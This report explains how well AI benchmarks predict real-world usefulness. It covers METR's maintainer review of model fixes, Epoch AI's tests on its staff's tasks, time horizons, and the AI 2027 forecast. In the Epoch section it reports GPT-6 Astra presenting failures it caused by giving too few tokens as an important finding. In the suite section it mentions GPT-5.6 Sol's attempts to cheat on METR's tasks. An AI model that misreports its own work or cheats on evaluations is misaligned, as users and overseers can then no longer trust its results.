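Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so a rejection doesn't prove that a fix was bad. To measure this noise, METR also gave them 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

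Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automated grading (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 fixes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Over that range, METR's averages imply a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but its size is less certain than the published error suggests.

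Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which tests hardly measure. A forecaster who watched only the benchmark score would have missed much of that progress.

METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often maintainers would accept the work of current models.

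To convert this gap into a time lag, a forecaster needs to know whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that held the record at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. Given these standard errors, the gap could be widening, steady or closing.

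METR also looked for valid fixes that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 tasks and found a valid fix for only one of them. OpenAI found far more tests that were too strict in its own audit, but it examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### Could a model do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first large round, published in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the round covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

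Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

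GPT-6 Astra had almost no room left to improve on some closely watched benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the abstract puzzle benchmark. One reason people expect too much of a model with a high score is that human abilities tend to go together. A person who could solve those mathematics problems, for example, would surely notice that a token limit had ruined an experiment.

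A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements first, since they did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. A draft with one serious mistake can also take an employee a long time to check and fix.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and were roughly level there, but on Epoch AI's work Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. The index, which is built from benchmarks, was therefore a poor guide to which of the two would be more useful in this office.

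This evidence resembles a real job more closely than most benchmarks do, but it comes from one small organisation. The graders also knew exactly what they wanted, so an outside client might be easier to satisfy.

The way Epoch AI chose the tasks also made models more likely to fail. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the team removes every task that models master, no model will ever meet the standard on the tasks that remain. How often the team has to remove a task is therefore a better sign of progress. The chart task's removal also suggests that models will reach a milestone such as "AI can do a researcher's job" one task at a time, without a single obvious date.

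### How much should people infer from a score?

People often call the difference between test results and usefulness the *benchmark-reality gap*. Adamczewski thinks the phrase fits because he has misjudged the gap himself. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA's graduate-level science questions, he would have predicted "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than he saw when models scored about 50%.

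Burnham replied that people expect more from benchmarks than they should. He thinks it is safe to infer that a model that does well on GPQA can answer other self-contained science questions of the same kind, unless the developer has trained the model on the test. The score was never meant to show how much the model would help a working scientist.

Adamczewski accepted this but doubted that it helps much in practice, because nobody can say exactly which tasks are similar enough. He gave GDPval as an example. The GDPval paper presented the benchmark as an early sign of automation, but in his view, the high scores haven't shown up in productivity statistics. Burnham thought the name had misled people. GDPval's tasks are as self-contained as fixing a single bug, and models that fix bugs have changed how software engineers spend their day without replacing them. He expected something similar in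 other office jobs.

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree mainly about why the mistake keeps happening. Burnham blames careless inference, which people can correct by reading the tasks. Adamczewski agrees that he was naive, but suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a test, so even careful authors will keep overestimating what a high score means. Results from METR and Epoch AI partly support him, because in both cases models failed on qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as readable code and a clear chart. These results don't refute Burnham, who can answer that passing hidden tests was never the same as satisfying a maintainer.

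Burnham also thinks AI has already had large effects. Companies have spent enormous sums on it, and customers pay for it. He argues that even if progress had stopped at about GPT-4's level, businesses would have spent years finding uses for a computer that handles language well. People who took early benchmark results seriously may have been right about AI's importance but wrong about the timing, which is what matters to someone who wants a date.

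### METR's attempt at a lasting unit

METR created its time horizon partly to close this gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear and proposes measuring AI in terms of what people can do. A length of time still has meaning if someone replaces all the tasks, whereas a percentage becomes useless when its benchmark saturates.

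METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

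The time horizon is *h*, because the model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours.

Measuring models by how long the tasks they can do would take a programmer puts them on one scale, even if no ordinary benchmark could test them all. According to Lee, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer two seconds, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks, and GPT-5 could do three-hour ones.

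METR (2026) explains that a time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

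An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. METR gives three reasons. The task times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. And the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

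### The suite runs short of hard tasks

The unit may last, but METR still needs tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

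As hard tasks ran short, once-minor choices in analysis began to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its statistical model had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

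Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's long tasks are more likely than its shorter ones to have estimated rather than measured times.

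Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact values. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, that would make the date of a milestone such as "week-long tasks" more than five months earlier or later.

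Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always makes it harder for models by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, two-minute tasks were almost as hard as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumed the second increase would take as long as the first would predict it too early.

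METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon has therefore outlasted its original tasks, but nobody yet knows how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to other work.

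Data from AI companies suggest that the difference could be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models, both at 80% success. The METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a lag of nearly two years if each doubling takes 4.5 months. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, which would make the lag longer.

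These ratios are rough. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the models. The companies' figures come from everyday work, where staff may give AI different tasks from the ones METR would choose. Even if the true ratio were only eight, the lag would still be more than a year.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 team used a benchmark's saturation date to forecast a milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) asks when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's time horizon trend. The other, called benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, and has two stages:

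T = S + G / v

*S* is the date when RE-Bench saturates and *T* is the date when the superhuman coder arrives. *G* is the progress still needed after saturation, in months of work by human researchers without AI help. The authors split it into several gaps between RE-Bench and real engineering, estimated each one and added them up. *v* is how many times faster progress becomes because AI helps with the research. (In the full model this speed-up grows over time, so *v* is an average.)

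For the first stage, the authors treated a score of 1.5 as saturation because they thought the best human experts would score about that. They fitted an S-curve to past scores, which required guessing the highest possible score. For the second stage, two of the authors and an outside forecasting group each estimated the gaps. Their median estimates add up to between 30 and 75 months, depending on the forecaster.

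All the forecasts gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027, and the AI 2027 scenario has one arriving that March. Even if RE-Bench had saturated at the start of 2026, only 14 months would have been left. Under the formula, getting through 30 months of progress in that time requires AI to speed up research by an average factor of about 2.1, and 75 months requires about 5.4. A smaller speed-up would be enough if the gaps turned out to be smaller than the medians.

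RE-Bench did not saturate that early. Its best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, well short of 1.5, according to the results of AI Digest's survey.

### Revisions and criticism

Co-author Eli Lifland updated the model behind AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* in June 2025. The revised version describes his new dates as noticeably but not greatly later, with a lower but still substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. By 2026 the team was forecasting a similar milestone, an "automated coder", by combining three methods, and each author chose how to weight them.

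The team also estimated in 2026 that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace also applied to the superhuman coder, it would arrive between about May and December 2027 instead of in March. Naam's figures suggest a longer delay, since the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times as long as either company's internal ones.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal objected, among other things, that the predicted saturation of RE-Bench didn't match the team's time horizon forecast, although both were supposed to describe the same AI systems. The team liked this analysis and agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model. They also agreed that the benchmark's maximum score was a guess, but thought that fitting a curve with a guessed maximum was better than fitting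 none. Titotal wrote most of the critique before Lifland's update, and thought the new model addressed some of the objections but not most.

Other critics object to listing gaps at all, because people are not very good at judging which abilities a job requires and tend to discover more gaps once AI closes the ones on the list. Epoch AI's tests show how this can happen. Someone listing what a model needs to run a small experiment might include coding, statistics and planning, but not the sense to ask why 22% of the runs returned nothing. If the list is always incomplete, the method will tend to give dates that are too early.

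### Which stage is more uncertain?

Most of the uncertainty lies in the second stage. The three sets of forecasters roughly agreed on when RE-Bench would saturate, but their estimates of the remaining gap differed by up to 45 months. Even if AI had doubled the pace of research, the largest difference would still be almost two years.

A rough calculation gives the shares. If the errors in the two stages are independent, their variances add up:

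Var(T) = Var(S) + Var(G / v)

Suppose the standard deviation is six months for the saturation date and 18 months for the time needed to close the gaps. These assumed figures are consistent with short-range benchmark forecasts that missed by several months and with the forecasters' disagreement about the gaps. The variances are 36 and 324, so the saturation date accounts for 10% of the total variance. Learning the exact saturation date would reduce the standard deviation of the final forecast only from 19 months to 18.

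If the standard deviation for saturation were 12 months, its share would rise to about 31%. The errors are also probably not independent, because faster AI progress would bring saturation forward and close the gaps sooner. An early saturation date would then be evidence that the milestone is nearer too, and would be more useful to a forecaster than one would infer from the 10% share.
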